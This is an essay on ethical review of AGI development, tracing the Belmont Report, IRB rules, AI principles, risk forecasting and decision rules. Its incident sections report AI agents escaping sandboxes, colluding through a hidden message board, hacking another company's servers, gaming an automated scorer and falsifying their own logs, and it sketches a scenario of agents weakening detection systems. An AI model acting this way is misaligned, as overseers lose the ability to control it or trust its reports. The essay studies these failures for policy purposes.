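# Ethical review of AGI development: weighing the benefits of AI against its risks

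## What ethical review is and how it came to be applied to AI

In an ethical review, reviewers examine a project against stated ethical standards, then approve it, attach conditions to it, delay it or refuse it. Hospitals and universities have reviewed research on people this way for about half a century. Many governments, scientists and AI companies now favour some version of this procedure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Their strategy is to keep building AGI, because the benefits could be very large, while someone looks for the risks, judges whether the benefits justify them, and sets conditions on the work.

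### The Belmont formula

The central idea comes from medical research. In 1974, after a run of scandals, the US Congress set up a national commission to work out the ethics of experiments on people. In the best known of these scandals, the Tuskegee study, doctors tracked untreated syphilis in poor black men in the rural South and kept effective treatment from them long after other patients could get it. The commission published its conclusions in April 1979 in a report named after the conference centre where its members had met for four days in 1976. The report is available today from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as *Read the Belmont Report*.

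The commissioners settled on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Beneficence matters most here, and the commissioners expressed it as two rules, "do not harm" and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms".

The Belmont Report acknowledges that its two rules, to do no harm and to maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms, conflict. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard had held that a researcher should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. But nobody can learn what is harmful without exposing someone to a risk of harm. The rules therefore do not settle any case, and reviewers must decide each time "when it is justifiable to seek certain benefits despite the risks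 involved".

The commissioners pointed out that "risk" means a chance of harm, while "benefit" means something of value, regardless of how likely it is. A fair comparison therefore has to consider the probability and size of both the possible harms and the hoped-for benefits. They conceded that "balance" and "favorable ratio" are metaphors and that reviewers would rarely have numbers to work with. They still wanted reviewers to be methodical by checking the assumptions behind the study, describing the nature, likelihood and severity of each risk separately, comparing the investigator's estimates with the findings of other studies, and considering other ways of getting the same benefit. They also held that no benefit justifies brutal or inhumane treatment, and that risks to the person in the experiment should normally carry special weight against gains to everyone else.

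Two passages in the Belmont Report bear on AI. The first applies beneficence to "the entire enterprise of research" as well as to single projects, and requires members of the larger society to recognise the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge, without assigning that task to any particular body. In the second, a footnote, the commissioners declined to make policy on social experimentation because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical research, and left the matter to a successor body.

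### What a review board checks, and what it leaves out

Federal departments wrote the principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule. They first issued it in 1991 and amended it in 2005, according to HHS's *Excerpts from the January 19, 2017 Revised Common Rule Preamble*, before a larger revision in 2017. The regulation gives the decision to a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Such boards existed before 1979, but the commission gave them a set of reasons on which to base their decisions.

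HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lists what a board must find before it approves a study. The researchers must have minimised the risks to subjects through sound design and, where they can, by using procedures that the patients would undergo anyway. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. The researchers must choose subjects fairly, with particular care for people who are easily pressured, such as children and prisoners. They must also obtain informed consent, which requires telling volunteers the foreseeable risks in language they can understand and letting them leave at any time without penalty. Where relevant, the board also considers privacy and how the researchers will monitor safety as results come in.

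Under the criterion on risks and benefits, a board should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. The drafters give an effect on public policy as an example. The exclusion is still law. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the Justice Department's version in the government's online code of regulations, contained the same sentence in July 2026.

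There is a decent case for barring review boards from considering the harm that research findings may do to society. A hospital committee has no special skill in forecasting a discovery's social effects, and a committee free to block research because it disliked the political implications would have a power few people want it to have. But in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advises HHS, observed that both the benefits and the harms of AI research may reach everybody, yet a board may count only the benefits. The panel added that AI research gains from this mismatch because its most important harms fall on groups and not on individual subjects.

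Most AI research never reaches the stage where a board weighs its benefits against its risks. The Common Rule covers only research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so research that a company funds itself is largely exempt. The research must also involve a human subject, defined as a living individual "about whom" an investigator gathers information. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a separate review board for AI grant proposals at Stanford, reports that university boards, including Stanford's, tend to read this definition literally. They treat a study of an algorithm as not being about people, even when the algorithm learned from people's data. The federal advisory committee SACHRP considered this a misreading, because in its view nobody had meant boards to ask whether a photograph from a website is really "about" the person in it.

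The dispute has a limited effect because exemptions cover most of the remaining research. Researchers can reuse data without full review if the data are public or if they cannot readily identify anyone in them. Social media posts and medical records without names both tend to qualify. The panel concluded that much AI research is therefore "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people behind the data, since the exemptions date from before anyone could identify people by combining large datasets. The panel expected the few studies that do reach a board to count as minimal risk. That usually means an expedited review by the chair or an experienced member, who may approve a study or ask for changes but cannot refuse it. The panel also thought these studies would very likely receive a waiver of consent.

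Elisa Hurley, who then led the research-ethics association PRIM&R, describes a harm that an ethics board would have missed in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022). American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to predict which patients would gain from more intensive care. Its designers used patients' past health spending to measure medical need. Black patients, who as a group have less money and less access to care, had spent less, so the algorithm rated them as less needy and they received less care than they should have. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the bias in 2019. A board would have examined only the harm to people whose records were used to train the algorithm, which was small, and not the harm to patients whose care the finished algorithm affected.

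Federal officials returned to the subject in September 2024. *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (Azar, 2024) describes a workshop that month at which the HHS office in charge of research protections discussed the use of AI in research and how the Belmont principles apply to it. The panelists reached no consensus about what to do next, according to *OHRP Workshop Highlights Artificial Intelligence Uses, Concerns in Human Research* (Mintz, 2024).

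### What the companies mean by AGI

Unlike a hospital algorithm, which does one job, AGI would do most jobs, though the companies trying to build it disagree about what counts as AGI. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's definition therefore requires AI to surpass people rather than match them, to do so in paid work rather than in thinking, and to act on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", which he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work by itself for days or weeks at a time.

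The definition of AGI matters in practice. If a reviewer set a condition that took effect "when a company reaches AGI", it would apply at a different point for each company, and each company would decide for itself when that was. To be usable, a condition has to name something that outsiders can test.

There is less disagreement about the benefits. Dragan and colleagues expect faster and more accurate diagnosis, teaching fitted to each pupil, and help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change. They also think small organisations could take on problems that only large, well-funded institutions can tackle today. These forecasts come from a company that stands to profit if people believe them. Still, critics of the strategy mostly question whether the benefits justify the risks, rather than whether such an AI would be useful.

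The same paper sorts the risks into four kinds. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person, such as a cyberattack that AI makes easier. Misalignment means that the AI pursues a goal its makers did not intend. For example, a system asked to get cinema tickets might hack the booking site to take seats other people already hold. Accidents are harms that neither the user nor the AI intended. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, firms and AI systems, with no single one at fault. At their most severe, several of these risks are existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

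Dragan and colleagues write that with a technology this powerful, "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". Read literally, that is far stricter than anything in the Belmont Report, and no project of any size could meet it. The Belmont Report says that risk can perhaps never be eliminated. In practice, the company reduces the risks it can see and goes ahead, as the Belmont Report describes.

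### How the formula reached AI

Medical ethics was an obvious model for people who wanted rules for AI, and Bernstein and colleagues note that many sets of AI principles resemble it or draw on it outright. (Whether principles can work in a field without medicine's professional discipline is a separate dispute.)

The Asilomar AI Principles were an early and influential set. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, drew them up with researchers at a conference in California in January 2017. The 23 principles cover topics from research funding to superintelligence. The first sets the goal of creating "beneficial intelligence", and a later one calls for efforts against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is probability times size, both of which the commissioners had asked reviewers to estimate. But the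 scale was new, because the principles considered risks to humanity as a whole and focused on the long-range effects that an American review board must ignore.

OpenAI's Charter followed in April 2018. In it, the company made promises about its own conduct, with the stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI committed to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The second commitment was meant to keep a careful developer from neglecting safety because a rival was about to overtake it, a problem hospital boards don't face.

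Governments followed in May 2019, when the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI. These cover broad and sustainable benefit, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The members revised the text in May 2024, after chatbots had made general-purpose AI a political subject. Among other changes, they added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. In November 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a longer Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It comes closest to a review in the medical sense because it combines a principle of proportionality and doing no harm with an ethical impact assessment, in which governments and developers are supposed to identify benefits and risks before a system is used. Neither text is legally binding.

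*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, counted 84 such documents, most of them dating from after 2016. (Another count, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, found 63.) No single principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Doing good, which the Belmont formula pairs with avoiding harm, appeared in only 41. The survey also found that documents often used the same word to mean different things, and differed over who should act on it and how. It shows that many institutions agreed on a vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that they agreed on what to do.

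The right to refuse was also lost when ethical review moved from medicine to AI. A volunteer can decline to join a drug trial, and the whole medical system relies on that right because it means the people who carry the risk have accepted it. The AI principles call for transparency and, in UNESCO's case, public participation, but they give people who will live in a world with AGI no way to refuse.

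The strategy is still in use. On 16 November 2026 two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI and that regulation has to change as the technology does. Their main proposal is to vary the pace of AI according to risk. Lower-risk applications may move faster, while systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without depending on the companies that make it, and they ask for continuous monitoring and for reports of incidents and near misses. They also urge the European Union to enforce its existing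 AI law and not to weaken it under outside pressure.

Reversibility is a useful addition to the older formula, since a mistake that nobody can undo leaves no room to learn from it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism text calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for development and deployment, but it also recommends a "proportionate, risk-based approach". These are in tension, because no benefit can justify setting aside an absolute prerequisite, whereas a proportionate approach accepts some risk for a good enough reason, and somebody has to decide how much. The commissioners of 1979 faced the same problem and dealt with it by ruling out a few things entirely and leaving the rest to judgment.

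### The four steps of a review

Reviews of this kind vary, but they all have four basic steps: anticipate the harms, weigh them against the benefits, decide, and enforce the decision. To see these steps in an ordinary drug trial, suppose a hospital team with a federal grant wants to test a new blood-pressure tablet on 300 volunteers.

To anticipate the harms, the researchers use laboratory results and earlier trials of similar drugs to list what might go wrong, such as dizziness, falls in older patients and strain on the kidneys. Under the HHS text, they must describe the reasonably foreseeable risks to every volunteer and, where appropriate, warn that there may be others that are currently unforeseeable. The board will not consider what happens if the tablet succeeds and doctors then give it to millions of people who would have done better to exercise more, because that is a long-range effect.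 In a review of AGI, nearly all the questions worth asking are about long-range effects.

The board then weighs the likelihood and seriousness of a bad fall or kidney damage against the strokes that the drug might prevent among the volunteers and the value of finding out whether it works. It counts only the risks that the trial adds, not those of the treatment the patients would receive anyway. No equation gives the answer, but the members can draw on experience, because blood-pressure drugs have a long record and the harm a fall can do is known.

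The board then decides by majority vote at a meeting that must include someone whose main concerns are outside science. It can approve the trial, require changes or reject it. Suppose it approves the trial on condition that the team exclude people with kidney disease and take a blood sample from every participant after two weeks. If it had rejected the trial, it would have had to give the researchers written reasons and a chance to reply.

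The team may not begin the trial until the hospital has certified the board's approval to the funding department. It may not change the plan without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate danger to a volunteer, and it must promptly report any unexpected problem that puts people at risk. The board reviews a trial like this one at least once a year and can suspend it if volunteers start collapsing. The hospital's managers may stop a trial the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has rejected. Federal departments enforce these rules through funding, since they support such research only at institutions that have promised in writing to follow them. An AI company that pays for its own research has no grant to lose, so its reviewers will need another way to enforce their decisions.

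## Can the risks of AGI be anticipated?

Reviewers can weigh only the harms they know about. Ethical review of AGI therefore assumes that someone will identify each serious harm while there is still time to change the decision. A warning is of little use if it comes after millions of people depend on a model, or if an engineer raises it in time but nobody passes it on to the people making the decision.

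The assumption can fail in three ways. In the blood-pressure trial, the researchers might never have thought of kidney damage. They might have thought of it but expected one case in 100,000 when the true figure was one in 100, or expected it after ten years when it came after ten days. Or the blood tests in week two might have shown failing kidneys, but the trial continued because the technician blamed a faulty batch or had no authority to stop it. These failures need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "unforeseen" afterwards. More imagination would have helped only with the first. The second needs better forecasting, and the third needs someone whose job is to act on the test results.

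### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the best-known argument against relying on foresight in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life its makers can change it easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, laws, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The mistake was understandable, because the commissioners had seen only a few thousand cars, and smog and mass road deaths did not come until there were millions.

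The dilemma applies to some AI systems more than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to copy. Once firms have reorganised their work around AI, they will also resist giving it up, much as commuters resist giving up cars.

For years, a lack of knowledge made the risks of AGI hard to anticipate. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) summarises a systematic review from a 2023 journal issue, in which McLean and colleagues found only 16 articles on AGI risk to include. They sorted the risks into six groups: AGI escaping its owners' control, AGI with unsafe goals, unsafe development, AGI with poor values, inadequate management, and existential risk. Most of the articles were philosophical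 discussions. Few were peer reviewed, hardly any modelled the risks, and the field had no standard terms.

The literature has grown a great deal since. The MIT repository opened in August 2024 with 777 risks drawn from 43 published frameworks, though it covers all AI, not just AGI. Earlier writers could only argue about whether an AI would escape its owners' control, but researchers now have small cases to study. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a report on AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents had invented results, some had tried to hide what they had done, and others had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running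 software safely.

A list of 777 risks creates a new difficulty, because it does not tell reviewers which ones to worry about.

### Four methods and where they break

The broadest method is the impact assessment. The people running a project write down what they are building, who will use it and who else it might affect. For each group, they list what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what might prevent it. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment is one example, and several AI conferences ask authors for a short version. An impact assessment fails when the people filling it in cannot imagine the harm or have reasons not to look for it.

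*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 computing researchers at private companies about the harm their work might do to society. Four things influenced whether and how they dealt with it: their relationship with product teams, a culture that prioritized innovation and speed, disagreements and misconceptions about what social impact means, and a lack of support. Only the misconceptions are a problem of foresight, while the other factors determine whether anyone has the time, standing or help to look for potential harm.

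Earlier studies that Deng and colleagues review support a similar conclusion. Ashurst and colleagues read the impact statements that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, required from authors in 2020, and found them very uneven. Interviews with academics showed that many lacked the training to think about unintended consequences and had few chances to work with people from other fields. Rubambiza and colleagues found that researchers cared a good deal about social impact but gave it less emphasis to keep the support of collaborators, funders and peer reviewers. None of these studies compares researchers' predictions with what later happened, so they offer reasons why foresight might be poor but don't measure how accurate it is.

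Threat modelling comes from computer security and is narrower. Analysts start with something they want to protect, such as a power grid, and list who might attack it and what money, skill and access each attacker has. They trace each attack from the first step to the damage and ask which step is hardest. For a biological weapon, the hardest step might be gaining practical laboratory skill rather than finding published facts. A model that can coach a beginner through laboratory work would then be more dangerous than one that can recite a textbook. The analysts finish with a ranked list of scenarios and, for each, the step that AI would have to make easier.

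A threat model's usefulness is limited by how complete its list of attackers is. Analysts who have thieves and foreign spies in mind may not defend against the software they are testing. They also tend to miss attacks that combine several weaknesses, each of which looks harmless alone.

Analysts can turn a threat model into a test by setting a capability threshold, the level of ability at which an AI would remove the hardest step in a scenario. They then build evaluations, which test what a model can do, and run them on each new model. A model that scores below the threshold may go ahead, and one that reaches it needs stronger safeguards first. The large AI companies build their safety frameworks around this idea. It is attractive because nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, as long as the tests detect it when it does. Governments use evaluations too. The UK's AI Security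 Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 of the most capable systems in areas including cyberattack, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Evaluations go wrong when a model's behaviour in the test doesn't reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that METR could not say with confidence how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was because the model tried to cheat so often. A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Misbehaviour is still a bad sign in that case, but good behaviour may show only how the model acts when it expects someone to be watching.

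Expert forecasting directly estimates the likelihood and timing of harms. An organiser writes a question with a deadline and a clear way to judge the answer, asks a panel for probabilities, combines them, and scores the forecasts once the answer is known. This gives reviewers a probability and, over time, shows them which forecasters to trust. However, forecasting can only cover harms that someone has thought to ask about.

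### How good the forecasts have been

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

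| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
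| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

The mathematics forecast is the most striking because the forecasters, who were wrong by 28 years, had all published at leading AI conferences. Todd did not do much better, giving such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

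Still, these five misses are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones, because they had the same cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who expected a return to the old pace were wrong on question after question. If progress had slowed, the same forecasters might have done well.

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that AI research would automate itself and reach superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that progress on the numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%. However, the scenario also predicted that the largest AI company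 would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion for that month.

If the forecast date for a model is too early, reviewers prepare safeguards before they need them, which wastes money and may delay something useful. If the date is too late, the model arrives before anyone has set conditions for it. Most of the forecasts in Todd's record were too late.

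Forecasters were poor at predicting what AI would be able to do, but they correctly predicted that GDP and employment would barely respond in the short run. Neither result is strong evidence of how well they can predict harms, because almost all the questions concerned test scores, revenue and economic effects.

AI may soon do much of this forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. But a review mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a major cyberattack is within a year if the company releases a model with particular safeguards. Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. They are also hard to score, because once the company releases the model or decides not to, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

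### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research groups later published accounts detailed enough to distinguish failures of foresight from other failures.

People had broadly foreseen OpenAI's hacking incident. Researchers and policy analysts had been giving such warnings for years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). In 2025, Google DeepMind gave the example of an AI that hacks a cinema's booking site, and OpenAI's agents later did something similar to get a good score. Engineers had known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well.

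Nolan recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of its sandbox after being told to try, and had emailed a researcher about it. In May, OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had got round its restrictions to post results on a public website. METR also published its 44 incidents that month.

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It had left off many of the safeguards it uses on public products to see what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks out of 898 that no OpenAI model had solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of them may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks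 seldom gave up, and those with the most time to reason tried increasingly risky actions.

The first signs came weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents going online when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

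On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed one of the weaknesses, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the message board. But the leaders of the response did not understand what the board had been or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

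OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data had been affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to part of it. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were responsible for the breach, and it said so publicly the next day.

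All three failures appear in this story. Even specialists had not imagined some of what happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, lists five things she was badly wrong about when she started work, after OpenAI had already admitted responsibility. She had expected a few separate escapes. Instead, 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them had joined the attack. She had not expected so many channels of communication, or agents that gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

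She was also wrong to assume that the agents were trying to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce them and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. For the same reason, they tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which was the last thing that surprised her. The falsification was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat.

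An ordinary evaluation would have struggled to predict this attack, because it measures what one model can do with one task, and these agents pooled their discoveries and computing power across hundreds of tasks. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Companies set capability thresholds so that they can learn this before damage occurs.

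It is harder to prove that OpenAI misjudged the likelihood of an escape, since nobody seems to have published a probability beforehand. But OpenAI's choices suggest that it thought an escape unlikely. It had tested the sandbox and trusted it. It already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably true, though OpenAI now knows what to look for.

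The third failure did the most harm. OpenAI had evidence in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. Agents were moving through a network they should not have been able to reach, which was reason enough to stop the evaluation even if nobody had imagined a swarm of agents. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because security staff see many alerts, most of them probably trivial, and those on call on 27 June could not know which one would end up in the news. But OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

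OpenAI paused some of its training and changed how staff respond to the most severe alerts. It now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the people on call needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The new rule does not require better forecasting, but it would not help if an agent could keep the alarm from sounding.

### Coping with what nobody foresaw

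One answer to poor foresight is to review in stages. Reviewers approve a small step, watch what happens and then decide on the next one, so they never have to foresee everything at the start. Hospital boards already do this when they review long trials every year. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

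The institute has also had to apply the method to itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of its test design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made those changes by October and could resume most of its testing. A hospital board would recognise the sequence of suspension, conditions and restart, but here the institute both set the conditions and announced that it had met them.

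Staged review works only if reviewers can see what happens between stages, and that is getting harder with AI. In May 2026 the institute described how the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode. By December, tests of new models showed that many of the properties that make them possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). The institute had identified the right problem but got its timing partly wrong, as did most of the forecasters in Todd's record.

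Collingridge argued that, since nobody can know a technology's effects early, people should make decisions that are easy to correct. They should choose technologies they can still change at low cost once the effects appear, and avoid becoming dependent on a single design. Applied to AI, this favours releasing a model to a few users before many, keeping it on the company's servers instead of publishing the weights, and making sure that a hospital which adopts an AI system can still run without it. However, withholding the weights makes it harder for outsiders to study and improve the model, and a hospital that keeps its old system running has to pay for both systems.

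The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and recover from them. He argued that most predicted dangers never occur, and that precautions use up money and effort that people could have spent on building general strengths such as wealth, knowledge and good hospitals, which help against almost any danger. He also argued that precautions stop people from learning, because nobody discovers what is safe without trying it. He accepted anticipation where people can reliably predict a danger and know how to prevent it, but wanted more resilience in other cases.

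Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the current version of this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands or on training every model to behave well. They want many kinds of defence, and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

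Their argument relies on a claim about speed that Narayanan and Kapoor had made in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that it can change society only as fast as people and organisations change. In one of its examples, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. If this is right, society will have time to notice harms and adapt, whether or not anyone predicted them. Todd's record gives the claim some support, since AI's abilities far exceeded the forecasts while GDP and employment hardly changed.

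Slow organisations give some protection against harms that spread through adoption, such as job losses, but the Hugging Face attack is evidence that they give much less protection against an AI that acts directly on computer networks. The agents went from a new message board to control of another company's servers in under a week, and no institution had to adopt anything first. OpenAI's slowness also helped the agents, because the company did not connect what its own staff had seen in May with what Hugging Face had announced until 20 July.

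### Harms that nobody can undo

Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI and the rest of the industry learned from the attack. Resilience is supposed to work this way, but it requires that somebody is left to recover and that they can tell something went wrong. Human extinction would leave nobody to recover. A permanent loss of human control over AI would also rule out recovery, because the people who learned from the mistake could no longer correct it.

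Wildavsky's supporters can reasonably reply that many catastrophes start small and that general defences can stop them from growing. Secure networks, spare power supplies and fast vaccine production would help against a wide range of attacks, including some nobody has thought of. They can add that refusing a technology may also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found. Both points are right, and they make a good case for spending more on resilience. But they do not show that a reviewer can approve a step that might end in extinction and plan to correct it afterwards. General defences make disaster less likely, but someone still has to decide beforehand whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

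Staged review and reversible decisions have a similar limit. They work as long as each step is small and reviewers can undo it, but it is hard to know which step is the last one of that kind. Cotra describes how such a step could pass unnoticed. Agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it and then draw in each new generation of models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to them. No single stage would look like a catastrophe to the people approving the next model. Writing in August 2026, Cotra thinks the most capable agents will probably be able to establish such an operation within about six months. This is one investigator's personal forecast, and the later stages of her scenario are far more speculative than the first.

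For harms like these, reviewers have to set their conditions in advance and rely on near misses for evidence. The Hugging Face attack was an unusually informative near miss because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra doubts the next warning will be as clear.

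## How benefits are weighed against risks

Once reviewers know which harms are possible and roughly how likely they are, they must decide whether the benefits justify the risks. The Belmont Report left this decision to judgment. Later writers have offered more definite rules, and four rules come up repeatedly in arguments about AGI: expected value, precaution, fixed risk thresholds and marginal risk. Each requires different information, and a reviewer can approve an AI under one rule but refuse it under another.

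### Four decision rules

Expected value needs the most information. Reviewers multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. They therefore need a probability for every outcome that matters and a single scale for comparing cures with deaths. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives an example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people kills 8,000 people on average. If reviewers also count the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future, the expected loss from the same risk is 10 billion lives.

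Häggström takes expected-value calculations seriously but does not rely on them alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss soon leads to absurd results. On the largest estimates of the future population, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a global catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. He thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off such a catastrophe is probably higher than that.

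Under the precautionary principle, a reviewer has to identify a credible threat but does not have to estimate its probability. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Stricter versions of the principle put the burden of proof on the developer, so AGI would not be approved until its developer had shown it to be safe.

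The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that refusing a technology also carries serious risks, so a rule against all serious risks forbids every option. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule in 2006, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when nobody has reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. With AGI, the probabilities are unreliable and extinction is surely unacceptable. But it is hard to say that people care little about the gains if they include cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them.

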